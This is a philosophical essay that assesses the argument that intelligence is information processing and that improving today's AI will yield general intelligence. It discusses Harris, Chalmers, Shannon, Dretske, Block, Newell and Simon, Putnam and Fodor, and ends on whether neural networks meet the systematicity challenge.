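# Whether intelligence is information processing, and whether narrow AI leads to general AI

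## The argument from information processing to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that is competent at a wide range of tasks, usually judged against the range humans can do. One popular argument for expecting AGI starts from the premise that intelligence is information processing in physical matter, meaning the systematic transformation of states that carry information, whether in a brain, a computer or anything else. Computers also process information, so on this view they will eventually become generally intelligent if people keep improving them. The argument draws on the computational theory of mind, the position in philosophy and cognitive science that the mind is a computing system and thinking is a kind of computation. It also draws on the history of AI, in which machines have mastered one task after another.

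The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016) made the argument in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk with about 6.2 million views on TED's website. Harris said that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming must find something wrong with one of three assumptions: that "intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems", that "we will continue to improve our intelligent machines", and that humans do not stand "on a peak of intelligence".

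Harris calls the first assumption "a little bit more than an assumption". He points out that people have already built narrow intelligence into machines, some of it superhuman. He adds that brains, which are only atoms, show that "mere matter" can produce general intelligence, "an ability to think flexibly across multiple domains". He concludes that if people keep building systems of atoms that behave more and more intelligently, they will eventually build general intelligence, unless something interrupts them. The speed of progress does not matter, he argues, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". The third assumption concerns how far machines could go beyond people, so an argument only for human-level general AI does not need it.

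Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, had already made the same argument from the brain to the computer, but defined general intelligence slightly differently, as the ability to learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar contexts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter version in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025 (extracts in Shimabukuro, 2025). He said that AI will keep getting better until it can do everything that people can do, because "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. This reason supports the idea that a digital computer could do everything people can do, but Sutskever does not separate that from the question of whether continued improvement in AI will lead there.

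### Algorithms, neural networks and language models

An algorithm, such as long division, is a procedure with steps so exact that someone could follow them without knowing what they are for. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that makes this idea precise. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. The machine's current internal state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. The head starts on the first stroke. If it reads a stroke, it moves right and the machine stays in the same state, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops.

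The rules of a Turing machine are the same whether its tape is paper or magnetic film. Computation here means processing states according to a rule that depends on their form and not on the material they are made of. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine when given a description of it on the tape. Ordinary computers can do this too, within the limits of their memory, which is why one device can run a payroll, a flight simulator and a chess program.

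The builders of the leading AI systems mostly let the systems learn from examples instead of writing the rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the method. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on the neurons of the brain. In the usual design, each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on a large number of examples. In a network that processes images, the first layers may learn to detect edges without anyone programming them to, and deeper layers combine these edges into shapes and faces.

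A trained neural network carries out a computation even though no person wrote its rules. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993), the philosopher David Chalmers counts neural networks, Turing machines and ordinary programs as ways of specifying a computation.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict which word or piece of a word comes next in a passage. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and act, for instance by operating other software. Improving an AI system can mean several things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training, while recent gains have come increasingly from the later training and from extra computation while the model is in use.

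A narrow AI system performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well. The usual example is a program that plays chess, a game with a fixed board, a limited number of pieces and a few well-defined rules. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chess program cannot do the dishes or diagnose an illness. A person can play chess, work out why an opponent left the room angry, and years later describe the scene in a novel. Large language models are harder to classify as narrow or general. They write code, translate and summarise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes them as "general-purpose AI", but the label is loose enough to include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. General-purpose AI in that sense falls well short of AGI, and how far short depends on which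 of several rival definitions of generality one adopts.

### The four premises

With the unstated steps filled in, and the claim about superintelligence left out, the argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence consists in information processing.
2. Computers can carry out that processing.
3. Improvement of AI systems will continue.
4. Improving present systems leads to generality.

Harris asserts the first and third premises outright. He leaves the second mostly implicit in the talk, moving from atoms to machines with little comment, though his 2015 essay mentions "a suitably advanced digital computer". The second premise needs its own defence, because the fact that brains are matter shows only that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent, not that a computer can be. Stomachs are also matter, but computers can't digest food. The fourth premise is implicit in his remark that any progress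 is enough.

Premises 1 and 2 support the possibility claim, which is that at least one program a computer could in principle run would make it generally intelligent. This claim does not establish how to find that program, how much computing power it would need, or whether today's designs are close to it. The path claim, which is that continued improvement of the present kind of AI system leads to general intelligence, needs premises 3 and 4.

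Van Rooij and colleagues accept the first claim and reject the second. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, but argue that even an engineer with perfect data on human behaviour and free use of any machine-learning method, present or future, could not produce a human-like system in any feasible amount of time. They say the AI field has mistaken a theoretical possibility for a practical one. Their proof might fail, but their position is coherent, which is enough to show that premises 1 and 2 do not entail the path claim.

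Chalmers (2010) was optimistic in *The Singularity*. On balance, he thought human-level AI was possible, and more likely than not to arrive before 2100. But he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and nobody had come close to finding them.

### Two readings of premise 1

"Intelligence is information processing" can mean that describing intelligence as information processing helps to explain it (the weak reading), or that intelligence consists in the right information processing, so anything that does that processing is intelligent (the strong reading). Chalmers makes nearly the same distinction between "computational explanation", the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour, and "computational sufficiency", the thesis that the right computational structure is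 enough for having a mind.

His comparison with digestion shows the difference. A stomach goes through a sequence of states, each causing the next, and a computer could be set up so that its states follow the same pattern. In that sense the stomach implements a computation. But the computer would not break down any food, so the computation cannot be what makes the process digestion. The strong reading, which Chalmers defends, holds that intelligence is different, and that a system is intelligent because of the computation it implements. The psychologist Robert Epstein rejects even the weak reading. In an essay that the Santa Fe Institute discusses, he writes that "we are organisms, not computers" and that the information-processing metaphor has produced few if any insights.

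Harris's wording shifts between the two readings. He first calls intelligence "a matter of" information processing, later "just a matter of" it, and at the end he calls information processing "the source of intelligence". Only "just a matter of" clearly expresses the strong reading, since the source of something need not be the whole of it.

How much this matters depends on what counts as intelligence. If intelligence includes understanding, or having a mind at all, the weak reading does not establish the possibility claim, since an accurate computer model of a process may be only a model, just as a simulated hurricane gets nothing wet. If intelligence means performance, the weak reading comes much closer to establishing the claim, because so much of what intelligence produces is itself information. For example, a simulated chess player makes real chess moves, and a valid proof from a simulated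 mathematician is a proof.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind or intelligence. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he sets such objections aside by stipulating, for his argument, that intelligence is measured by behaviour. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

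If AGI is defined by performance, rejecting premise 1 does not by itself refute premise 4. Someone who agrees with Searle can still expect that improving today's systems will yield a machine that does any intellectual job a person can do, while believing that the machine will understand none of it. They would share this forecast with the argument's supporters but disagree about how to describe the machine, and perhaps about how to treat it.

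Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that no computation could duplicate certain human abilities. If they are right, premise 2 fails for any task that depends on those abilities, and so does premise 4, since present AI systems run on digital computers. Landgrebe and Smith take a similarly uncompromising position in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, and accuse Harris of never asking what intelligence is. Chalmers replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that people could then build a different sort of machine that uses whatever processes the brain relies on. That would keep artificial intelligence possible in a broad sense, but it would not support the path claim.

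Chalmers also gives two arguments for human-level AI that do not mention information processing. According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, people will become able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and such a simulation would be an AI. According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it as well. Both arguments assume that the brain is a law-governed mechanism, which is a weaker assumption than premise 1. But the methods they suggest are copying a brain neuron by neuron and evolving programs through variation and selection, either of which could succeed even if language models never led to human-level AI.

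### From "could" to "will"

In support of premise 3, Harris argues that intelligence is so valuable that only something on the scale of a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could permanently stop people from improving their machines. This seems too quick. Chalmers's list of things that could prevent the creation of AI includes disasters, but also disinclination and active prevention, since people might decide that they do not want it. Premise 3 is reasonably well supported as a forecast for the next few years, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most experts expect AI to go on improving, and that sustained investment should drive progress through 2030. It also says that there is substantial uncertainty about which new abilities will emerge and whether current shortcomings will be resolved, so one can be confident in premise 3 and still have considerable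 doubt about premise 4.

A quantity can rise forever without reaching a given level, so the phrase "any progress is enough" is misleading. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence is followed by increases of 5 percent, 2.5 percent, and so on. He is discussing machines that are already smarter than people and are designing their successors, but the arithmetic is the same at any level. The gains compound to a total of about 21 percent, so they would never produce general intelligence if it lay 30 percent above the starting point.

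Progress on one task also need not lead toward general intelligence. A chess program can get stronger every year without getting any closer to washing dishes. Harris speaks of systems that show "more and more intelligent behavior", which assumes that gains on separate tasks are progress along a single scale toward general intelligence. They may be, especially when one system improves at many tasks at once. Whether they are has to be determined by studying the systems, because neither the existence of brains nor the nature of information processing can establish it in advance.

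Chalmers calls a way of producing intelligence an "extendible method" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligence. Not every successful method is extendible. Biological reproduction, for example, regularly produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not yield geniuses. Chalmers applies the idea to the step beyond human level. Premise 4 depends on a similar claim about an earlier stage, that the present way of building AI is extendible all the way from today's systems to general ones.

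Harris never says in the talk that the machines of 2016 were the right kind to improve. "We just need to keep going" could cover any amount of rethinking, including scrapping every current design. The claim is much easier to accept on this broad reading. If general intelligence is possible in a computer, and people search for long enough by every available means, they may well find it. But the broad claim is not about neural networks or language models in particular, and it gives no reason to think that improving an existing system is a step towards general intelligence.

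## What "information" and "processing" mean

The premise that intelligence is information processing is hard to assess without knowing what "information" and "processing" mean. Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers use both words in several technical senses. In some senses the premise is almost impossible to deny, and in others it is a specific theory of the mind that could be false.

### Shannon information

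The mathematician Claude Shannon wanted to work out how much a telegraph line or a television channel can transmit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages, and measured information by how uncertain the selection is before it happens. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than an expected one. The average over all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy of the source:

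H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + pₙ log₂(1/pₙ)

For a fair coin, each side has probability 1/2, so every toss carries log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and tails carries log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. A toss of a coin with heads on both sides carries no information.

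Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, rise with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total when one choice is split into successive steps.

The same arithmetic can measure how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result, but gets it wrong at random one time in ten. Before the report, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterward, the reported side has probability 0.9, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The report has removed the other 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the coin and the report.

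If the friend always reports the opposite of what happened, the mutual information is still a full bit, the same as for a friend who is always right, because anyone who knows the pattern can work out from the report which side came up. Mutual information therefore measures correlation, whether or not the report is true. It also doesn't measure meaning, which Shannon called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In his introduction to Shannon's theory (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*), the mathematician Warren Weaver imagined a relay with two positions, one standing for the whole King James Bible and the other for the word "Yes". Choosing between them involves one bit, even though the Bible is much longer. In *Computation vs. Information Processing*, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino add that a string of gibberish such as "2#r %h@" can carry more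 Shannon information than the word "avocado" if the gibberish is less expected.

### Natural information and representation

In everyday speech, information is about something. Smoke carries information about fire, and spots carry information about measles, because each sign is physically connected to what it indicates. Philosophers call this natural information. The best-known account is in Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which tried to build a theory of content on Shannon's mathematics. According to Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is so when the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

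It follows that natural information is always true. If smoke carries the information that there is a fire, there is a fire. Dretske wanted this result because he thought of information as something that can yield knowledge, and nobody can know a falsehood.

Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, and hardly any signal that animals or machines rely on would meet that condition. Scarantino gives the example of a doorbell in a neighbourhood where children ring and run away. The probability of a visitor, given the ring, is then below 1, so on Dretske's definition the ring does not carry the information that there is a visitor at the door. Many philosophers have therefore weakened the condition, so that a signal only has to make something more probable. Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Information processing, computation, and cognition*, accept that, as a consequence, spots can carry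 natural information about measles in a patient who does not have measles, provided that measles is more likely with those spots than without them.

A representation is an inner state or a sign that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full. They mean this by convention, even when a careless conductor rings three times on an empty bus. Signs can also get their meaning from evolution, as with vervet monkeys' different alarm calls for different predators. A monkey that gives the eagle call for a harmless bird has made a mistake. Spots on a patient without measles are not a mistake in this sense, although a doctor may mistake them for a sign of measles. Philosophers disagree about whether representation is natural information plus something else, such as a biological function,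 and about whether a machine's symbols can mean anything to the machine.

### Digital, analog and generic computation

A digital computation manipulates strings of digits according to a rule. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation and information*, use "digit" for any state that the machine can reliably distinguish from its other states, so a digit need not stand for a number. Letters are digits in this sense, so sorting words into alphabetical order is a digital computation. Turing machines and ordinary computers both work this way.

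Analog computers are less familiar because engineers have largely stopped building them. Maley's *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) describes one of their standard parts, a mechanical integrator, which adds up a changing quantity over time. A small upright wheel rests on a large turntable, which spins at a constant speed and turns the wheel. The wheel turns faster the farther it is from the turntable's centre. An operator moves the wheel so that its distance from the centre always matches the quantity, then reads off how many times the wheel has turned.

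Suppose the turntable spins once a second and the wheel has a radius of 1 centimetre. At 5 centimetres from the centre, the wheel turns five times a second, and at 10 centimetres it turns ten times a second. If the quantity is 5 for two seconds and then 10 for one second, the wheel makes 20 turns. This equals the area under the graph of the quantity, found without anyone writing down a digit.

Maley thinks a computer is analog if a physical quantity in it, such as a voltage or an amount of rotation, grows and shrinks with the quantity it represents. The second hand of a clock is analog in this sense even if it moves in ticks. Most philosophers say instead that analog computers differ from digital ones in using continuous quantities. Maley thinks this is wrong, because engineers also built analog computers with elements that jump from one value to another.

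Brains may not fit either description. Neurons communicate by trains of brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike either happens or it doesn't, which looks digital, but its timing and the rate of firing vary continuously. To cover all these cases, Piccinini and Scarantino define a generic sense of computation, in which a system computes when it performs its function of manipulating states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of, so they call the states medium-independent.

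A process is medium-independent if it requires no particular physical effect, which is a stronger condition than being possible in different materials. Candles, fireflies and light bulbs all produce light, but light is a particular physical effect, so producing it is not medium-independent. Sorting a list requires no such effect, and anything with enough distinguishable states and the right organisation can do it.

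Maley argues that medium independence has two readings and fails on both. On one, too many things count as computers, and on the other, the brain processes that neuroscientists call computations do not count. Piccinini's definition relies on medium independence to explain computation without mentioning representation. If the definition fails, computation may have to involve representation, and the claim that the brain computes would then also imply that it represents things.

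### Why computing is not the same as processing information

The idea of computation entered the study of the mind from mathematical logic, through the work of Turing and of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. McCulloch and Pitts argued in 1943 that networks of neurons perform digital computations. The idea of information came from communication and control engineering. By the 1950s many researchers pictured the brain as a computer that takes in information from the environment, processes it and uses it to control the body, and they gradually stopped distinguishing computation from information processing. Piccinini and Scarantino call the belief that the two are the same the foremost myth in the area.

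Piccinini and Scarantino's example of computing without information is a computer that alphabetizes a list of meaningless words. The words represent nothing and need not correlate with anything outside the machine, but the computer sorts them just as it would real words. The process need not involve Shannon information either. If the programmer fixed the list in advance and the sorting procedure is deterministic, the next step is never uncertain. Piccinini and Scarantino admit that the machine's later states carry natural information about its earlier states, but they set this aside because theories of cognition mostly concern information about an organism's surroundings.

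Some philosophers would reject the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls their position the semantic account and sums it up in Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". But the idea that the mind computes was borrowed from the mathematical theory of computation, which doesn't require symbols to stand for anything.

Piccinini and Scarantino give the digital-to-analog converter as an example of information processing without digital computation. This component of a music player turns a string of digits into a varying voltage. It transforms states that carry information, but it does not produce a new string of digits from an old one.

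It is harder to say whether information can be processed without any computation, even in the generic sense. Piccinini and Scarantino argue that it cannot. They reason that whether a state carries information depends on probabilities or on what the state stands for, not on its material, so any processing of information must be the processing of medium-independent states. But a thing can carry information in a medium-independent way even though the process that transforms it depends on its material. Exposed photographic film, for instance, carries natural information about a scene, and developing the film makes that information easier to use, but the developer works only because of the chemistry of silver salts. In the blog post *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, Piccinini allows for such cases and says that medium-dependent information processing does not entail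 computation. That view seems better, and it leaves a gap in the popular argument, since a person could accept that brains process information and still deny that they compute.

### Marr's three levels

People who agree that a system computes may still describe it at different levels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits a 1976 report by the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio with a way of separating these levels. Researchers can ask what problem a system solves, which procedure and representations it uses, and which physical mechanism carries out the procedure. Marr later illustrated the levels with a cash register.

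At the top level, a cash register adds. It should add instead of, say, multiplying because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, and a free item should leave the total unchanged.

At the level of the algorithm, the register needs a way of writing numbers and a procedure for combining them. With decimal digits, it can add 2.75 and 1.50 from right to left. The hundredths add up to 5. The tenths add up to 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. The ones and the carried 1 add up to 4, which gives a total of 4.25. A register that uses binary digits reaches the same total by different steps.

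At the physical level, an old cash register has toothed wheels and a new one has transistors. Either could carry out the decimal procedure, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to identify the hardware, just as knowing that the machine adds is not enough to identify the algorithm.

"Intelligence is information processing" could be a claim about any of these levels except perhaps the last. It might mean that a system is intelligent if it gives the right outputs for its inputs, or that it must also produce them by the right kind of procedure. A register that stored every sum in a huge printed table would count as an adding machine on the first reading but not on the second, because it would look up each answer instead of adding the digits.

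### A tree, a thermostat, a bacterium and a lookup table

The rings of a tree carry natural information about its age and about past weather, since a wide ring makes it more likely that the year was good for growth. Trees sometimes grow two rings in one year or skip one, which can mislead a person counting them. This is not an error by the tree, because it does not use its rings to track the years. The rings store information, and processing begins when a scientist measures them.

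In an old-fashioned thermostat, a two-metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The position of the switch carries natural information about the temperature, and the system transforms that information into a command. The rule "below 18 degrees, turn on the heating" can also run on a microchip, so the control part of the thermostat arguably computes in the generic sense. One could even say the thermostat represents the temperature. If someone holds a match under the strip in a cold room, the thermostat misrepresents the room's temperature, at least by the standard of what its makers built it to do.

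Bacteria do something more complicated. *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction at random. It is too small to compare the sugar at its front and back very accurately, so it compares concentrations over time. Receptors on its surface respond to the current concentration, while slower chemical changes to the same receptors record the last few seconds. When the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so on average it drifts toward the sugar. The bacterium therefore has a memory. It also follows a rule that does not depend on its chemistry, since a small robot could use the same rule to find a lamp. And it has something like a capacity for error, since it will swim toward some sugars that fit its receptors but that it cannot use as food.

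These three cases show that a system can carry information, process it and perhaps represent its surroundings without being intelligent in any sense that bears on AGI. Saying that a thermostat has a very small amount of intelligence does not help much, because the quantity of processing is a poor guide to intelligence. A video decoder cannot play chess, though it handles millions of bits a second, far more than a person playing chess takes in from the board.

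The philosopher Ned Block devised a harder case in 1981. Imagine a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length, written out in advance by a team of programmers. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the reply that comes next. It could discuss a novel or explain a joke, and its replies would be as good as the programmers' own. If asked for 17 plus 25, it would print 42 without doing any addition, and it would look up a reworded version of the question in a separate entry.

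No one could build this machine. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, or roughly 2.4 bits per character for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. By his formula, there are about 2 to the power of 2,400 plausible texts 1,000 characters long, a number with more than 700 digits. Counting patterns longer than about eight letters, which he ignored, would lower that number, but even at 1 bit per character it would have about 300 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. This is a good objection to the suspicion that a real machine is secretly a complete lookup table. If a real system converses well on topics that nobody anticipated, it must be using a more compact method than looking up whole conversations.

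Block's point is about what "intelligent" means, though, and we can test a definition against a machine that could never be built. The table turns input symbols into output symbols by a strict rule, so it processes information and performs a digital computation. He concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the entries. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers.

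Someone who judges intelligence purely by performance, as Chalmers did for the sake of argument, can instead accept that the table is intelligent. But then information processing does not explain its intelligence, because an equally large table of random replies would process just as much information.

### Which versions of the premise say anything

Some versions of "intelligence is information processing" are nearly empty. Shannon's measures apply to the weather as well as to brains, and tree rings also carry natural information about their surroundings. Piccinini and Scarantino define generic computation broadly enough to include whatever neurons do with spikes, so they call it "a trivial conclusion" that cognition involves generic computation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise calls information processing alone "too generic" to specify the commitments of a computational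 theory of mind.

Other versions of the claim could be false. One is that thinking is digital computation, which Piccinini and Scarantino regard as an open question even if thinking certainly involves information. Another is that thinking consists of operations on representations, which some psychologists and philosophers deny. A still more specific version would name the procedure people use to understand a sentence or plan a journey. Such claims can guide research, and experiments can count against them.

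The strong reading of the premise has to be one of the substantive versions, because if information processing alone were sufficient for intelligence, thermostats would be intelligent. The strong reading instead requires the right information processing, so it depends almost entirely on what "right" means, which the popular argument doesn't explain. If any process that produces the right answers is enough, Block's table counts as intelligent. If the procedure also matters, someone has to specify which procedures count, and a machine could match human answers without using any of them.

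The choice of definition also affects the second premise, that computers can carry out the processing. If what matters in the brain is medium-independent, a different material could in principle do the same work. Piccinini and Scarantino note that digital computers can approximate analog ones by encoding continuous quantities as strings of digits. But if some of what matters depends on the brain's particular chemistry, as developing a photograph depends on silver, a digital computer might only simulate what the brain does, even if the brain is entirely an information processor.

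## The case that intelligence is computation

Anyone who thinks intelligence is the right kind of computation has to say which kind. On the classical, or symbolic, version of the computational theory of mind, thinking works much like an ordinary program, by applying rules to structured expressions of symbols. On the connectionist version, thinking is the activity of a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The versions can overlap, since a digital computer can simulate a neural network and a neural network can carry out the steps of a Turing machine. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), defend a broad form of the theory that leaves the choice open. They add that its supporters usually claim only that some important aspects of the mind are at least partly computational.

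### Universal machines and idealised neurons

Turing argued in 1936 that if a person can do a calculation by following exact rules, without ingenuity, then some Turing machine can do it too. Nearly everyone accepts this claim, now called the Church–Turing thesis. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. So if exact rules can capture intelligence, a universal machine with the right program and enough memory could be intelligent.

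The "if" in this argument has not been established. Turing was analysing people who do routine calculations, and intelligence may involve more than that. He also proved that no algorithm exists for most mathematical functions, so something can be precisely defined and still not be computable. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher William Rapaport replies that only a mathematical argument could show that cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. That is a fair answer to the claim that AI is impossible, but it does not show that cognition is computable.

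If only performance matters, the argument can assume much less. A person lives for a limited time and can distinguish a limited number of inputs, so a finite list could pair every input they might receive with a reply, and for any such list there is a program that produces the replies. But that program could be Block's lookup table. Universality therefore supports the premise that computers can match intelligent behaviour. It doesn't show that computation makes anything intelligent, or that anyone could find a program small enough to run.

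The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts applied Turing's ideas to the brain in 1943. They started from the discovery that a typical neuron either sends a full signal or sends none, and wrote these two cases as 1 and 0. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B, and fires if the signals add up to at least 2. It fires only when both A and B do, so it is an AND gate. With a threshold of 1, it would fire when at least one of them did, which would make it an OR gate.

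McCulloch and Pitts also allowed inhibitory connections, which stop a neuron from firing whatever else it receives. Suppose A and B also connect to another neuron with a threshold of 1, and the AND gate inhibits that neuron. If the signals arrive at the right moments, this neuron fires when exactly one of A and B does. Together with the AND gate, it can add two binary digits. For 1 + 1, the AND gate fires and the other neuron does not, which gives 10, the binary form of 2. Larger networks can carry out any combination of AND, OR and NOT. McCulloch and Pitts conjectured that such networks could also serve as the control unit of a Turing machine, and Stephen Kleene proved this in 1956.

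This proof about idealised neurons shows that very simple parts, wired together correctly, are enough for computation, so a brain could in principle compute without containing anything that looks like a computer. It does not show that real brains are wired this way, and the wiring matters, because transistors can also act as AND gates but a box of unconnected transistors doesn't compute anything. Real neurons also come in many kinds, and the rate and timing of their signals may matter as well as whether they fire. The model was soon useful in engineering, when John von Neumann drew on it in 1945 to describe the design of a digital computer.

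### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1976 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and creates, copies, changes and destroys those expressions. The expressions can stand for things in the world or for the machine's own instructions.

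"Sufficient means" says that enough of this machinery, suitably organised, can produce intelligence with the scope of a human being's. It does not imply that every such machine is intelligent, since a payroll computer is also a physical symbol system. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be a physical symbol system when someone works out how it functions. The hypothesis is therefore a symbolic form of the strong reading, at least for intelligence measured by action, and adds that there is no other way to produce general intelligence.

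Newell and Simon regarded this as an empirical hypothesis that researchers could test by building programs. Their program Logic Theorist was an early success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and one of its proofs was simpler than theirs. But theorems in logic are already strings of symbols, so they are the hypothesis's most favourable case. Many researchers then wrongly predicted that intelligent machines were only a few years away.

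Neural networks look like a bigger problem for the claim that symbols are necessary, because they now write code and do mathematics although nobody gave them rules for manipulating symbols. Whether they refute the claim depends on what counts as a symbol. A language model runs on digital chips, which manipulate strings of 1s and 0s, so at that level it is trivially a physical symbol system. But if symbols have to stand for things such as cats or numbers, as they did in Newell and Simon's programs, the hypothesis could be false, and finding out requires looking inside the networks.

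### Putnam and minds in different materials

The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the computational theory into philosophy in 1967, as a rival to the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. His argument relies on multiple realisability, the possibility that different materials carry out the same mental function:

1. Creatures with very different bodies can be in the same mental state. An octopus can be hungry, and so could a Martian made of silicon.
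2. If hunger were a particular kind of human brain state, a creature without that kind of brain state could not be hungry.
3. So hunger is not a kind of brain state. It is better to define it by what causes it and what it causes, including its effects on other mental states.

The position in the third step is called functionalism. A simple example is a machine that sells a drink for two coins. It has two states. In the first, a coin moves it to the second, where another coin makes it release a drink and return to the first. This description defines each state completely without mentioning what the machine is made of. Putnam suggested that mental states are like the states of a vastly more complicated machine, whose rules give the probability of each next state.

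Some philosophers, including Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, question how common multiple realisability is. Perhaps octopus hunger and human hunger are the same only in a loose sense, and a closer look would find either different mental states or similar mechanisms. Even if the same mind could exist in different materials, that would not show that the mind is a computation. Corkscrews can be made of many materials, for example, but pulling out a cork is not a computation. As Colombo and Piccinini note, functionalism can be true without the mind's organisation being computational.

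Putnam's argument would support the strong reading with the added premise that mental functions, unlike the function of a corkscrew, are medium-independent. This premise is plausible for playing chess or proving a theorem, but much less obvious for being hungry. Putnam later abandoned the theory and came to argue that almost any object could count as carrying out any computation.

### Fodor and the language of thought

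Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had a different objection to Putnam's machine. It has a fixed, finite number of states, but there seems to be no limit to how many different thoughts a person could have, given enough time and memory. Someone can think about their mother's child, their grandmother's grandchild, their great-grandmother's great-grandchild, and so on. Philosophers call this the productivity of thought. Thought also seems to be systematic, in that anyone who can think that Yael loves Ali can also think that Ali loves Yael. If each thought were a single state with no parts, like the states of the drinks machine, there would be no reason why someone who could think one of these thoughts could also think the other.

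Fodor's solution was that people think in an inner language, whose words combine into sentences according to rules. A finite vocabulary can then produce an unlimited number of thoughts. Someone who has the mental words for Yael, Ali and loving, and the rule that combines them, can think both that Yael loves Ali and that Ali loves Yael. People may be unaware of this language, and it need not resemble English.

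The theory also explains how a physical process can be rational. Someone who believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming and that methane is a greenhouse gas should conclude that methane causes global warming. A machine can draw this conclusion by matching the shapes of the expressions, without using their meanings, because logicians have found rules of this kind that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. I think this is the most impressive part of the case for classical computation, since it was long a mystery how physical causes could produce rational thought.

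Still, it is an argument to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how poor the competing explanations are. It also mostly supports the weak reading. Even if mental sentences explain why human thoughts come in families, a machine with such sentences need not be intelligent, as the Logic Theorist illustrates.

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this argument against connectionism, claiming that nothing in a neural network's design makes it systematic unless it implements a classical symbol system. If so, connectionist networks either fail to explain human thought or merely show how the brain runs a symbolic program. Connectionists replied that networks could be systematic in other ways, or that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed.

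### Have neural networks met the challenge?

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that productivity and systematicity no longer give us much reason to think the mind uses symbols, because modern networks show comparable abilities when held to the same standards as people. About 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Most of what such models write is grammatical, so mistakes alone don't explain the novelty.

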